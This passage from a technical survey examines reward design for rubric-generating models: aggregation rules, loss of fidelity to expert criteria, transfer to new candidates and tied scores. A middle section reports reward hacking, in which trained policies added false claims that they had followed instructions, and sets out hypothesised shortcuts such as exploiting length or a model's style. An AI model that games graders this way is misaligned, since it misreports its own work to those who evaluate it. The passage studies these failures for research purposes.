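The error rate alone was a poor predictor of the final result. When the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, training levelled off early. Accepting near misses on only one side produced fewer errors at the start but a worse final result, because it consistently pushed the model to overestimate or to underestimate.

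Using a correct checker once every ten steps mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. The equivalent for a rubric generator would be to mix in lists that people had ranked, although none of these experiments tested a ranking reward.

Correcting the reward for attenuation would achieve less. Dividing every total reward by the same factor leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Correcting only the rank term would restore its weight relative to less noisy terms such as format. Without this correction, the reliabilities in the earlier example would shrink differences in the rank term by about a third and leave the format term unchanged.

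### Borda, Kemeny and weighting by agreement

Combining the judges' rankings differently can reduce some errors. One alternative to a Borda count is Kemeny aggregation, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. The two rules disagree on the earlier example, in which three judges cast 18 pairwise votes. Two judges ranked the candidates A, B, C, D, and the third ranked them B, C, D, A.

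| Method | Combined order | Votes contradicted | Average rho with judges | Average tau with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B, A, C, D | 4 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Kemeny | A, B, C, D | 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Kemeny aggregation maximises the average tau with the judges' rankings, so it suits a tau reward as Borda suits a rho reward. With four candidates, a program can check all 24 orders, but finding the best order for a long list takes a great deal of computation.

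If two of three judges submit the same ranking, Kemeny aggregation returns that ranking regardless of the third judge's. This helps when the third judge has made a random mistake. But if the two agree because they share a bias, the third judge can't correct it, whereas under Borda the third judge still has some influence. That is a reason to prefer Borda for a panel that includes Claude and Gemini, although neither rule can remove a bias that all three judges share.

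Another option is to give less weight to lists on which the judges disagree. In the example, the average rho between pairs of judges is 0.2, so the list might get a fifth of the weight of a unanimous one. The trainer has to apply this weight to the advantages, because GRPO normalises the rewards and would cancel a weight applied to them.

Weighting lists by how much the judges agree should reduce random error, but it also gives less weight to close decisions, where a discriminative rubric is most useful. If the judges share a bias toward longer candidates, they will agree most when the candidates differ greatly in length, so those lists would get the most weight.

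Weighting the judges hasn't helped much either. Kohli measured the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges of the same ability would achieve, and stable reweighting methods closed at most 11% of it. A method based on the correlations between judges closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset to train a selector to choose between majority voting and more specialised rules, and it chose majority voting on all eight new datasets.

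Changing the judges looks more promising. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models were barely correlated (0.07). On a safety dataset, the three frontier judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges reached 71.3%. On RewardBench, where the frontier judges were far more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel scored 91.5%, while the three frontier judges scored 93.3%.

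## Can a generator earn the reward without writing better criteria?

A ranking reward depends only on how a rubric orders the candidates. Two rubrics that produce the same order earn the same reward, even if one lists what the task requires and the other lists features that merely tend to go with quality. The reward therefore doesn't measure rubric fidelity, which is how closely a rubric's criteria match what an expert would say the task requires.

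Essential requirements are especially easy to lose from a rubric. Suppose a user asks for a reply in Spanish and all four candidates are in Spanish. A criterion that requires Spanish adds the same amount to every candidate's total, so the rubric earns the same reward without it. The same is true if all four replies are in English, even though that is their worst flaw. If someone later applies the rubric to a fifth reply, the missing criterion could matter more than all the others.

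A generator that doesn't see the candidates learns which criteria raise the reward on average over many prompts. A criterion can raise the reward only on lists where the candidates differ on it. Capable models seldom reply in the wrong language, so a criterion requiring Spanish seldom raises the reward. Candidates nearly always differ a little in how well organised they are, so a criterion about organisation can raise it more often.

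### Higher accuracy, lower fidelity

Liu and Wang tested whether training a generator to separate responses also brings its criteria closer to an expert's. Their system, ReVeR (October 2026), uses the rubrics described earlier, which combine yes-or-no hard rules with principles scored from 0 to 100. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter generator to imitate a larger model's rubrics, then trained it with GRPO on about 7,000 pairs of responses, with five rubrics per prompt and a fixed evaluator.

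ReVeR uses a pairwise reward that gives nothing for a tie, so its results apply to rank-correlation rewards only by analogy. Still, both kinds of reward depend only on the order of the scores.

Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, is the measure closest to the generator's training goal. It rose from 68.1% to 69.1% on average over eleven sets of pairs, increasing on seven and falling on four.

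Liu and Wang measured fidelity with RubricBench, a benchmark in which experts wrote a rubric for each prompt from the instruction alone. The benchmark's matcher checks whether a generated criterion means the same as an expert's. Recall is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers, precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert's, and F1 combines the two. The table compares the generator before and after GRPO on 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts.

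| | Chat, before | Chat, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 31.1 | 27.4 | 47.2 | 39.2 |
| Precision | 37.5 | 29.3 | 48.3 | 39.0 |
| F1 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Preference accuracy | 52.7 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 62.1 |

The rubrics moved away from the experts' on every measure, while accuracy on the same prompts barely changed.

Wording may explain part of the fall. For the prompt "how to drink water", an expert criterion asked for a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher accepted the earlier generator's criterion about an organised presentation that is easy to follow, but rejected the later generator's "sufficiently clear and organized to be followed without prior specialized knowledge", which seems about as close. Wording is a less likely explanation for some other losses. On the instruction-following prompts, the expert criteria that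 were no longer matched included writing entirely in Spanish, writing entirely in capitals and using the five-line rhyme scheme of a limerick.

Whether lower fidelity hurts accuracy seems to depend on the task. On the instruction-following prompts, the trained generator ordered 37% of pairs correctly when its rubric covered no expert criteria and 72% when it covered three. On the chat prompts, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many expert criteria the rubric covered.

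### Why vague principles replaced hard rules

Two decent responses often meet the same number of hard rules, as happens in about 41% of pairs in ReVeR. The principles then determine the order. A tie earns no reward, so any graded principle that scores the two responses differently has a chance of earning it.

GRPO accordingly made hard rules a smaller part of the rubrics. On chat prompts their share of the criteria dropped from 48.2% to 37.8%, and on instruction-following prompts it dropped from 66.1% to 52.5%. Ties also fell, from 3.5% to 0.9% of chat pairs and from 4.1% to 1.4% of instruction-following pairs.

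The principles also became more generic. On chat, the share of criteria containing "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, and "organized" rose from 1.2% to 3.9%, while "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. The remaining hard rules matched expert criteria almost as often as before. Nearly all the lost precision came from the principles, which increased in number and matched less often.

These principles were poor at ordering responses. On instruction following after GRPO, hard rules decided 54.5% of pairs and ordered 77.1% of those correctly. Principles decided 43.1% of pairs and ordered 46.5% of those correctly, which is no better than chance. But random guesses still earn more reward than ties when ties count as errors.

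Under a neutral rule, which counts a tie as half right, accuracy would have fallen by an estimated 1.7 points on chat and a quarter of a point on instruction following, based on the published figures. Differences this small could be noise with so few prompts, but they give no sign that the trained generator became better at telling good responses from bad ones on this benchmark. Its average gain over all eleven sets may be more genuine, but Liu and Wang don't report tie rates for most of them.

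A rank-correlation reward with a neutral tie rule would remove the incentive to break ties at random. But it would still reward a generic criterion that is right 55% of the time, and give no reward for an essential requirement that every candidate meets. It would therefore probably cause a similar but weaker drift away from expert criteria.

### Models trained on the rubrics

Liu and Wang also used ReVeR's scores to train another model (the policy), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer prompts. They tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the best and worst of eight responses as each preference pair, and GRPO, with the scores as rewards. The policy averaged 53.9 on instruction-following and chat benchmarks before this training.

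| Policy training | With the generator before GRPO | With the generator after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| GRPO | 56.6 | 57.4 |

The trained generator did slightly worse under DPO and slightly better under GRPO. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so either difference could be due to chance.

The individual benchmarks hint at what changed. On MulDimIF, which tests explicit constraints, the trained generator lowered the score from 58.7 to 56.5 under DPO and from 58.7 to 55.6 under GRPO. On Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended requests, it raised the GRPO score from 52.5 to 56.0. This is what one would expect from rubrics with fewer explicit requirements and more general qualities. However, the GRPO score on IFBench, which also tests constraints, rose from 34.0 to 37.8.

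Ties may explain why the trained generator helped more under GRPO than under DPO. A group of responses with equal scores produces no update in GRPO, and graded principles make such groups rarer. DPO has less to gain from finer scores because it needs only the best and worst of eight responses, and Liu and Wang averaged two scorings of each response. Counting the tied groups in the two GRPO runs would test this explanation.

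### A policy that learned to vouch for itself

The clearest failure in these experiments came from a different reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which trains a generator and an evaluator in turns. Both earn reward when the evaluator picks the preferred response of a pair. When a policy is trained with GRPO, the evaluator compares each sampled response with the policy's default response twice, once in each order, and the reward is the share of comparisons that the sampled response wins.

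In Liu and Wang's tests, Rubric-ARM had the highest preference accuracy of the pairwise rubric systems, at 66.3%. But the policy they trained on it with GRPO averaged 51.8, which was below its starting point.

| | Before training | After training on Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.0 | 73.8 |
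| MulDimIF | 51.7 | 39.3 |
| Capitalisation constraints failed | 4% | 63% |
| IFEval responses ending in a summary or self-assessment, out of 541 | 10 | 133 |
| Of those, explicit claims of compliance | 1 | 56 |

The policy had learned to claim it had followed the instructions. This gave it an advantage with graders of open-ended answers, but most of that advantage disappeared after the adjustment for style.

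The added text also broke some responses that were otherwise correct. For instance, a reply that had to be entirely in lower case would fail if the policy added a capitalised sentence saying that it complied. IFEval's looser scoring method also tests each response without its first or last line and without its bold and italic marks. This method raised the policy's accuracy by 12.0 points and the starting model's by 2.4.

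An evaluator that only reads a response can mistake such a claim for evidence. ReVeR's evaluator can write and run a short program, so it can check a word limit by counting the words, whatever the response claims. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a prompt required the letter p at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. Both systems included this requirement in their rubrics. ReVeR's evaluator counted with a program and chose the right response in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's evaluator read the two responses and chose the wrong one every time.

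Each policy trained on ReVeR made at most two explicit claims of compliance. ReVeR also uses different rubrics and scores each response separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code. A program also can't check whether an explanation is sound, so claiming to meet such a criterion could still earn reward.

Training on Rubric-ARM doesn't always lead to self-certification. Xu and colleagues report that GRPO raised accuracy on IFEval's strictest measure from 72.5% to 76.2%, while Liu and Wang, starting from the same model, saw it fall from 72.1% to 63.4%. The two papers share two authors. Different training prompts, other settings or chance could explain the conflict, and repeated runs would help settle it.

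The same behaviour has appeared elsewhere, however. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers that a teacher had written with the rubric in view, then used rubric scores as rewards. After 600 steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's responses for referring to the rubric or praising their own correctness. One response earned full marks partly because it included the claim that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. When the researchers told the evaluator to give no credit for claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. When the teacher instead guided the model's own attempts token by token in the first stage, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and the stricter evaluation hardly changed the score.

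A better evaluator reduces this kind of exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that a policy had newly "met" during training on medical questions. With a weak evaluator, the share that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong evaluator, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Preference accuracy did not reveal Rubric-ARM's problem, probably because few response pairs in the benchmarks contained false claims of compliance. A generator trained on rank correlation could have the same weakness if its candidate lists contain no responses with such claims.

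### Shortcuts in a candidate list

A list-based reward may also have its own shortcuts. Those below are hypotheses about generators like Co-ReAct's, though some have related evidence.

A generator could also earn reward by writing rubrics that pick up on the size of the model that wrote each candidate. In Co-ReAct, the candidates come from Qwen3 models of three sizes. Suppose a list has two actions from the largest model and two from the smallest, and the judges always rank the larger model's actions first. A rubric that scored actions only on whether they had the larger model's style, and ordered each model's two actions at random, would earn an average reward of 0.9. If the judges put the larger model's actions first on only half the lists, and their rankings were unrelated to size on the rest, the rubric would still average 0.7.

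A model's size can often be identified from its text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a reply, and it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Sampling temperature was much harder to identify. A classifier picked the right one of five temperatures 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But these were chat replies, and a search action has far fewer words that could reveal a style. The generator would also have to express the difference as a criterion that the evaluator could apply.

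One test for this shortcut is to look at pairs in which the judges preferred the smaller model's action. If training improves the rubrics' accuracy on all other pairs but lowers it on these, the generator has probably learned to favour the larger model. Lists from a single model would provide a second check, although their candidates may be harder to separate for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

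Length is a better-documented risk. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics favoured fuller answers, and Shan and Shao give figures for that experiment. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness.

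That experiment trained a policy on fixed rubrics, but a generator might use the same shortcut by writing criteria that list many things to mention, if its judges share the preference for longer answers that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. To test for this, one could add relevant-sounding but useless detail to a low-ranked candidate and score it with rubrics from before and after training. If the padding raises its score more with the later rubrics, training has strengthened the preference for length.

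The most direct shortcut requires the generator to see the candidates. It could take one distinctive detail from each of A, B and C, such as a particular search term, and weight them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The four candidates would then score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which ranks them A, B, C, D whatever the details were. The generator would still have to work out the right order, but it would be judging the candidates itself and encoding its ranking as a rubric. Applying the rubric to new candidates for the same prompt would expose this, since they probably wouldn't contain those details.

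### Defences during training

The generators in Co-ReAct and ReVeR write criteria without seeing the candidates, so they can't tailor the criteria to one list. They could still write criteria that exploit a pattern across many lists, such as a preference for length. ReVeR's fidelity also fell even though its generator saw only the instruction.

The rubrics a generator first learns from may also matter. Rubric-ARM's generator also sees only the prompt, but according to Liu and Wang its initial training data came from a model that compared a better response with a worse one. Its F1 against the expert rubrics was 23.6 on chat and 34.9 on instruction following, lower than ReVeR's even after GRPO. One prompt asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years. The expert rubric required the response to ask for the missing interest rate. Rubric-ARM's rubric instead required multiplying "the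 given annual amount" by the number of years, although the prompt gave no annual amount. The two systems differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence about where the initial rubrics should come from.

Essential criteria can raise the reward when the candidates in a list differ more. If all four candidates are in Spanish, a rubric whose only requirement is Spanish earns 0.5 under a neutral tie rule. If only the lowest-ranked candidate is in English, the same rubric earns 0.8. Kang and colleagues select for varied wording, but that doesn't guarantee that candidates will differ on an essential criterion, because four differently worded candidates can all meet it.

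*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing failures deliberately by having a model write a response that meets every criterion in a rubric but still fails the task. The same model, in separate roles, then confirms the defect and revises the rubric to catch it, repeating the process for up to seven rounds. Across nine sets of pairs, preference accuracy averaged 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt and 77.1% for the full method. Keeping the adversarial aim without writing any responses gave 71.7%, and writing responses without the adversarial aim gave 72.8%, so most of the gain required both.

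RubricArmor revises rubrics by prompting and doesn't train a generator, but the same defective responses could go into the candidate lists used to train one. The judges who produce the reference ranking would have to notice the defect and rank the response low. Otherwise, the generator would earn the reward for criteria that also miss the defect.

It may also be worth including honest refusals to answer in the lists. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't settle. In one example, a response that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest response. If every candidate in a list gives a definite answer, the generator earns no reward for writing a criterion that would prevent this.

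Format terms offer little protection because they constrain the form of a criterion, not what it requires. "The response is accurate" can be a well-formed criterion, and ReVeR's rubrics became more generic even though invalid rubrics received no reward. A term that depends on content can offer more protection. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator to write rubrics for supportive conversations, with a weight for each dimension of support. The rubric has to prefer the right response and give the highest weight to the dimension that response uses most. This still ties the rubric to one response, which may not reflect what every good response needs.

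It also helps to keep the generator's reward separate from the success of the model it scores. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, the same model writes rubrics and attempts the subtasks. Rewarding both tasks for the final result could let the rubrics and attempts adapt to each other, raising rubric scores without improving the work. The rubric's reward therefore comes from verified outcomes. This keeps judges' biases out of the reference, but a rubric can still predict success from an irrelevant feature that the successful attempts share.

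### Comparing criteria with an expert's

Generated criteria can be checked directly against expert rubrics, but similar wording doesn't guarantee similar scores. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that supervised training produced rubrics with wording close to that of human-written ones. But rubrics from a model prompted with a few examples gave scores that agreed better with those from the human-written rubrics.

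The result also depends on how strictly a match is defined. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and expert rubrics for 105 medical questions from HealthBench. The F1 was around 0.5 with one matching prompt and as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. Changes in F1 during training are therefore more informative than its level, provided the matcher stays the same.

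*GenRubric* compares the rankings that the two rubrics produce, which avoids the matching problem but misses the same flaws as the training reward. Skalnes and colleagues propose editing the responses instead. A model makes the smallest changes that would let a response pass every criterion in the generated rubric, and an evaluator scores the result with the expert rubric. If the generated criteria are right, the score should rise.

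Rubrics from three prompted models had moderate rank correlations with the expert rubrics, but editing responses to pass Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics produced no gain on the expert rubrics. Editing them to pass Opus-5's rubrics fixed only 11% of the expert criteria that the responses had failed. When each edit addressed a single failed criterion, 82% to 87% of the edits satisfied no additional expert criterion.

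Edits in the other direction, which made a response fail the generated rubric, also made it fail 55% to 70% of the expert criteria it had passed. Generated rubrics may therefore help detect when responses get worse but give little guidance on how to improve good ones. These results come mainly from one model's responses, and the asymmetry didn't appear with responses from Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

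One could run the editing test on a generator before and after training it on rank correlation. If its average rho rises, but editing responses to satisfy its rubrics raises their scores on the expert rubrics no more than it did before training, the generator has become better at ranking candidates but not at stating what a response lacks.

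## Do the outputs still discriminate between candidates they were not trained on?

A rubric generator is useful only if its rubrics also rank candidates it was not trained on. One way to test this is to apply a generated rubric and an expert's rubric to the same new responses and compute rho between the two orders. *GenRubric*, published in August 2026, has the most direct test. None of its generators was trained with rank correlation over a whole list, so the results show how well other training methods produce rubrics that rank new responses as an expert's rubric does.

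### Generated and expert rubrics on the same responses

The test has 700 queries with expert rubrics: 300 from healthcare, 150 each from finance and law, and 100 from long-form research. Eight models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each query, and a fixed evaluator checked every response against both the expert rubric and the generated one. The top five generators in the table learned from preferences between responses. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which writes rubrics for research reports. "Pairs matched" is the share of response pairs for which both rubrics score the same response higher or both produce a tie.

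| Source of the rubrics | Rho | Pairs matched | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricRM-4B | 0.18 | 33% | 184 |
| RubricARROW-8B | 0.22 | 27% | 109 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 0.24 | 31% | 144 |
| RubricRM-8B | 0.26 | 35% | 188 |
| Lv and colleagues | 0.27 | 36% | 326 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.43 | 58% | 647 |
| GenRubric-14B | 0.46 | 61% | 1,266 |

Rho varied far more between subjects than between the two best systems. GenRubric-14B's rho was 0.65 on research queries and 0.32 on healthcare, while GPT-5.2's was 0.58 and 0.31. Using a different evaluator lowered GenRubric-14B's overall rho slightly, to 0.44.

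### Short rubrics and tied scores

GenRubric's rubrics are four to twelve times as long as those of the preference-trained generators. Rubrics with fewer yes-or-no criteria produce more ties, and ties seem to explain much of the gap. A random order would match about half of the pairs, but the preference-trained generators match only 27% to 36% despite a positive rho, so they must tie many pairs.

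The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many. Let s be the share of pairs that a rubric separates and C the share that it orders correctly. If the expert rubrics never tie, then

τ-b = (2C − s) / √s

Solving for s suggests that the preference-trained generators tie 45% to 59% of pairs, compared with 16% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for GenRubric-14B. Of the pairs they separate, four of the five rank about 65% correctly, and GenRubric-14B ranks about 70% correctly. If those four separated as many pairs as GenRubric-14B with the same accuracy they have now, roughly half of the gap in tau-b would disappear.

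Rubric length alone doesn't explain the results. GPT-5.2 nearly matched GenRubric-14B with rubrics half as long, and another prompted model, Kimi-K2.5, reached a rho of 0.37 with rubrics about as long as those of Lv and colleagues. Limiting every generator to the same number of criteria would separate the effect of length from that of content.

The test also applies Lv and colleagues' criteria as yes-or-no checks, although their generator was trained with an evaluator that scored each criterion from 1 to 10. This discards distinctions that the rubrics were meant to capture. GenRubric was trained on other queries from the two benchmarks that supplied 600 of the 700 test queries. The average rho values, however, exclude rubrics that give all eight responses the same score, which probably helps the generators with short rubrics.

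A separate test gave similar results. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared generated and expert rubrics on four benchmarks. They used responses from eight models, some of them newer than GPT-5.1, which Rubricon prompts to draft and revise its rubrics. The average rho was 0.25 for Lv and colleagues' generator, 0.17 for RubricRM-8B and 0.43 for Rubricon. When Lv and colleagues' generator also received example responses and any available reference material, its average rose to 0.30, so part of its disadvantage came from having less information.

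### Training without a reference ranking

GenRubric first imitates about 207,000 example rubrics. It then trains with a version of GRPO that needs no reference ranking, preference labels or other human annotation. For each query, the generator samples eight rubrics, and a fixed model writes one response to satisfy each rubric. The same model then scores every response with every rubric. A rubric's main reward is the average score of its own response under all eight rubrics.

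Suppose there are three rubrics. The response written for a broad rubric scores 1.0 under that rubric and 0.8 and 0.6 under the others, so the broad rubric earns 0.8. The response written for a narrow rubric scores 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, so the narrow one earns 0.5. The reward favours rubrics that cover the others' criteria, which probably helps explain why GenRubric's rubrics are so long.

The reward measures consensus among the rubrics, which can be wrong if they share a bias. If none of the eight rubrics mentions an essential requirement, adding it earns nothing, and if only one mentions it, that rubric gains very little.

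For the 8-billion-parameter model, rho rose from 0.17 to 0.32 with imitation and to 0.45 with reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, the model scored higher than all the preference-trained generators.

### Rewarding spread

GenRubric adds three smaller terms to the main reward. The first is the standard deviation of a rubric's scores across the responses, the second is the same measure for each criterion, and the third penalises criteria that always agree with each other. GenRubric gives each criterion its own reward and doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

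| Reward for the 8-billion-parameter generator | Rho |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.324 |
| Main reward only | 0.438 |
| With spread of the rubric's scores | 0.444 |
| With spread of each criterion's verdicts as well | 0.443 |
| With the penalty for repetition as well | 0.452 |
| All terms, weight on the rubric's spread raised from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.417 |
| All terms, weight on the rubric's spread raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.424 |

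Adding the two spread terms raised rho by only 0.005, which could easily be chance. Giving more weight to the rubric's spread made the result worse, but still much better than without reinforcement learning.

A possible explanation is that a strong reward for spread favours a rubric that depends on one divisive criterion over one that covers the task. If a share p of the responses meets a criterion, the standard deviation of its verdicts is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half of them meet it, 0.33 when one in eight does, and zero when all of them do. A rubric with one criterion that half the responses meet therefore has a spread of 0.5, while a rubric with ten such criteria, equally weighted and independent, has a spread of 0.16.

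Rubricon's results also favour coverage. Its pipeline drafts five rubrics, checks how often responses from a strong and a weak model meet each rubric's criteria, and keeps the rubric with the largest advantage for the strong model. This raised rho only from 0.359 to 0.364. A later step writes responses designed to expose gaps in the rubric and adds criteria for the problems it finds. This raised rho from 0.362 to 0.395. Removing criteria that favoured the weaker model, or that an evasive answer could meet, raised it again to 0.408.

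### Rewarding order

GenRubric has no version that rewards order, so its experiments can't show whether order is a better target than spread. Lv and colleagues did reward order, using 5,651 pairs of research reports. Three experts compared each pair, and the majority decided which report was better. A rubric earned +1 for scoring the better report higher and −1 otherwise. The table gives accuracy on about 570 held-out pairs.

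| Training | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Supervised | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| GRPO, a model's opinion of the rubric as the reward | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| GRPO, expert preferences as the reward | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| GRPO, both rewards | 65.2% | 65.7% |

Rewarding rubrics that put candidates in the right order worked better than rewarding rubrics that another model rated highly. The standard error is about two points, so the small gain from combining the rewards could be noise.

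Lv and colleagues also report that training widened the gap between the better and worse reports, as measured by Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The larger d mostly restates the gain in accuracy, because d determines the accuracy if the differences follow a normal distribution. For the 14-billion-parameter generator trained on preferences, d was 0.359, which predicts an accuracy of 64.0%, close to the measured 64.6%.

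They consider 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, a practical upper limit. This is the lowest limit consistent with the data, and would apply if experts were evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest. If experts were equally likely to disagree on every pair, a generator that always chose the side most experts favour would match about 92% of the majority verdicts. The room for improvement may therefore be much larger than the small gap to 71.4%.

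The trained rubrics were also useful as rewards for a research agent. On DeepResearchBench, the agent scored 41.8 before this training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics, and 49.3 after training with the trained generator's rubrics. However, the agent trained on the same queries as the generator, and its starting model had written some of the reports in the preference data, so its early reports were similar to ones the generator had trained on.

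A reward can also depend on both order and spread. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, a rubric earns the full reward only if it scores successful attempts above failed ones by at least a minimum margin. Neither approach protects rubric fidelity, which fell when Liu and Wang rewarded their generator for ordering pairs correctly.

### Subjects outside the training data

*GenRubric* also tests the generators on the non-finance subjects in ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. Neither stage of training included these subjects. Each query has three responses.

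| Model size | Rho before training | Rho after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.041 | 0.198 |
| 8 billion | 0.122 | 0.210 |
| 14 billion | 0.178 | 0.331 |

GPT-5.2 scored 0.193. All three generators improved, but the test is probably small. The published rates for choosing the best response are mostly multiples of 1/60, which suggests 30 queries and two runs. For a random ranking of three responses, rho has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the average over 30 queries has a standard error of about 0.13. The largest generator's result is clearly above zero, but its lead over GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

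Tkachenko and colleagues' results suggest that transfer depends heavily on the subject. Lv and colleagues' generator, trained only for research reports, had a rho of 0.36 on their selection of ProfBench tasks but only 0.17 on HealthBench. Co-ReAct's rubrics also helped agents that used other search methods, but that experiment did not test a different subject.

### Agreement shrinks among strong candidates

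The main test includes responses from both weak and strong models, and many of those are easy to tell apart. *GenRubric* also reports agreement on only the three responses that the expert rubric scored highest.

| Source of the rubrics | Rho, all eight | Rho, best three | Tau-b, all eight | Tau-b, best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.434 | 0.171 | 0.352 | 0.155 |
| GenRubric-8B | 0.452 | 0.209 | 0.364 | 0.195 |
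| GenRubric-14B | 0.457 | 0.179 | 0.370 | 0.164 |

A small part of the fall in rho comes from the shorter lists. If the scores are normally distributed, an average rho of 0.45 on lists of eight corresponds to about 0.39 on random lists of three. Average tau doesn't depend on list length in this way, and tau-b still fell by 46% for GenRubric-8B and 56% for GPT-5.2.

The generated rubrics may not be responsible for all of the lower agreement. When responses are close in quality, more of the difference in their scores comes from the evaluator's mistakes and gaps in the expert rubric, so even a perfect rubric's ranking would match the expert ranking less closely. Having two experts write separate rubrics for each query would show how much agreement is possible.

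The weak agreement is still useful for choosing between good answers. GenRubric-8B identified the best of the three about 55% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so about 43% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice.

### What happens as a policy improves

When GRPO trains a policy on rubric scores, all the candidates come from that policy. They are often more alike than responses from eight different models, and as training succeeds, more of them meet the same criteria.

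*RuACT* (2026) measured how often criteria separated responses during medical training of Qwen3-4B. It examined 122,768 cases, each pairing one criterion with one group of responses. Every response met the criterion in 36% of cases and none did in 25%, so only the remaining 39% helped to separate the responses. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, found that as training went on, a growing number of the initial criteria had given all eight scripts full marks at least once.

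In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both answers and rubrics, switching between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. Rewards were identical within 27% to 32% of groups through step 800, and within 44% by step 1,000. The answers may have become more alike as the policy improved, but the share of correctly formatted rubrics also fell from 95% to 82%, which may explain part of the increase.

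A generator trained on lists of mixed quality is poorly prepared to rank strong candidates against each other, because Spearman's rho gives little weight to the order of neighbours. Some training lists should therefore contain only strong candidates. Lv and colleagues did something similar by keeping the two best reports for each query, although experts disagree most on close pairs.

### Updating the rubrics during training

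Identical rewards can mean the rubric is too weak or the responses are equally good. RACE, a method from Chen and colleagues, tries to distinguish these cases by measuring how much the responses differ in wording and meaning. If they are nearly the same, RACE skips the group. If they differ, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and later trains the generator to separate them more widely.

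This has two weaknesses. First, responses can differ in wording and still be equally good, which leaves no difference in quality to detect. Second, the old rubric's scores determine which response should win, and a fixed rule breaks ties. When scores are tied, the generator can therefore earn reward for favoring a response that was chosen arbitrarily.

Even so, RACE's rubrics did better on independently labelled responses, scoring 49.2 on RewardBench 2 compared with 46.0 for EvoLM, which uses the fixed schedule. The share of groups with identical rewards averaged 24.5% over training and didn't keep rising.

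*DR Tulu* adds new criteria at each training step. A language model reads the question, the policy's latest responses and the existing rubric, then writes positive criteria for useful information that only some responses found and negative ones for bad behavior, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. The selection by standard deviation described earlier applies only to these added criteria. The initial criteria, which the model writes after a web search, stay in use throughout training, so an essential requirement isn't dropped when every current response meets it.

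Training without the added criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap grew during training. This is consistent with fixed criteria gradually ceasing to separate the responses, but the added criteria also contain new facts from the policy's searches, which could also explain the gap.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, keep the same criteria but change how much each verdict counts. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it describes how the chance of answering a question correctly depends on a student's ability. For a response of quality z, their method gives the probability of meeting a criterion as

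P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises with quality. The table shows this for three hypothetical criteria and four responses.

| Criterion | z = −0.5 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and sharp (b = 0, a = 2) | 16% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
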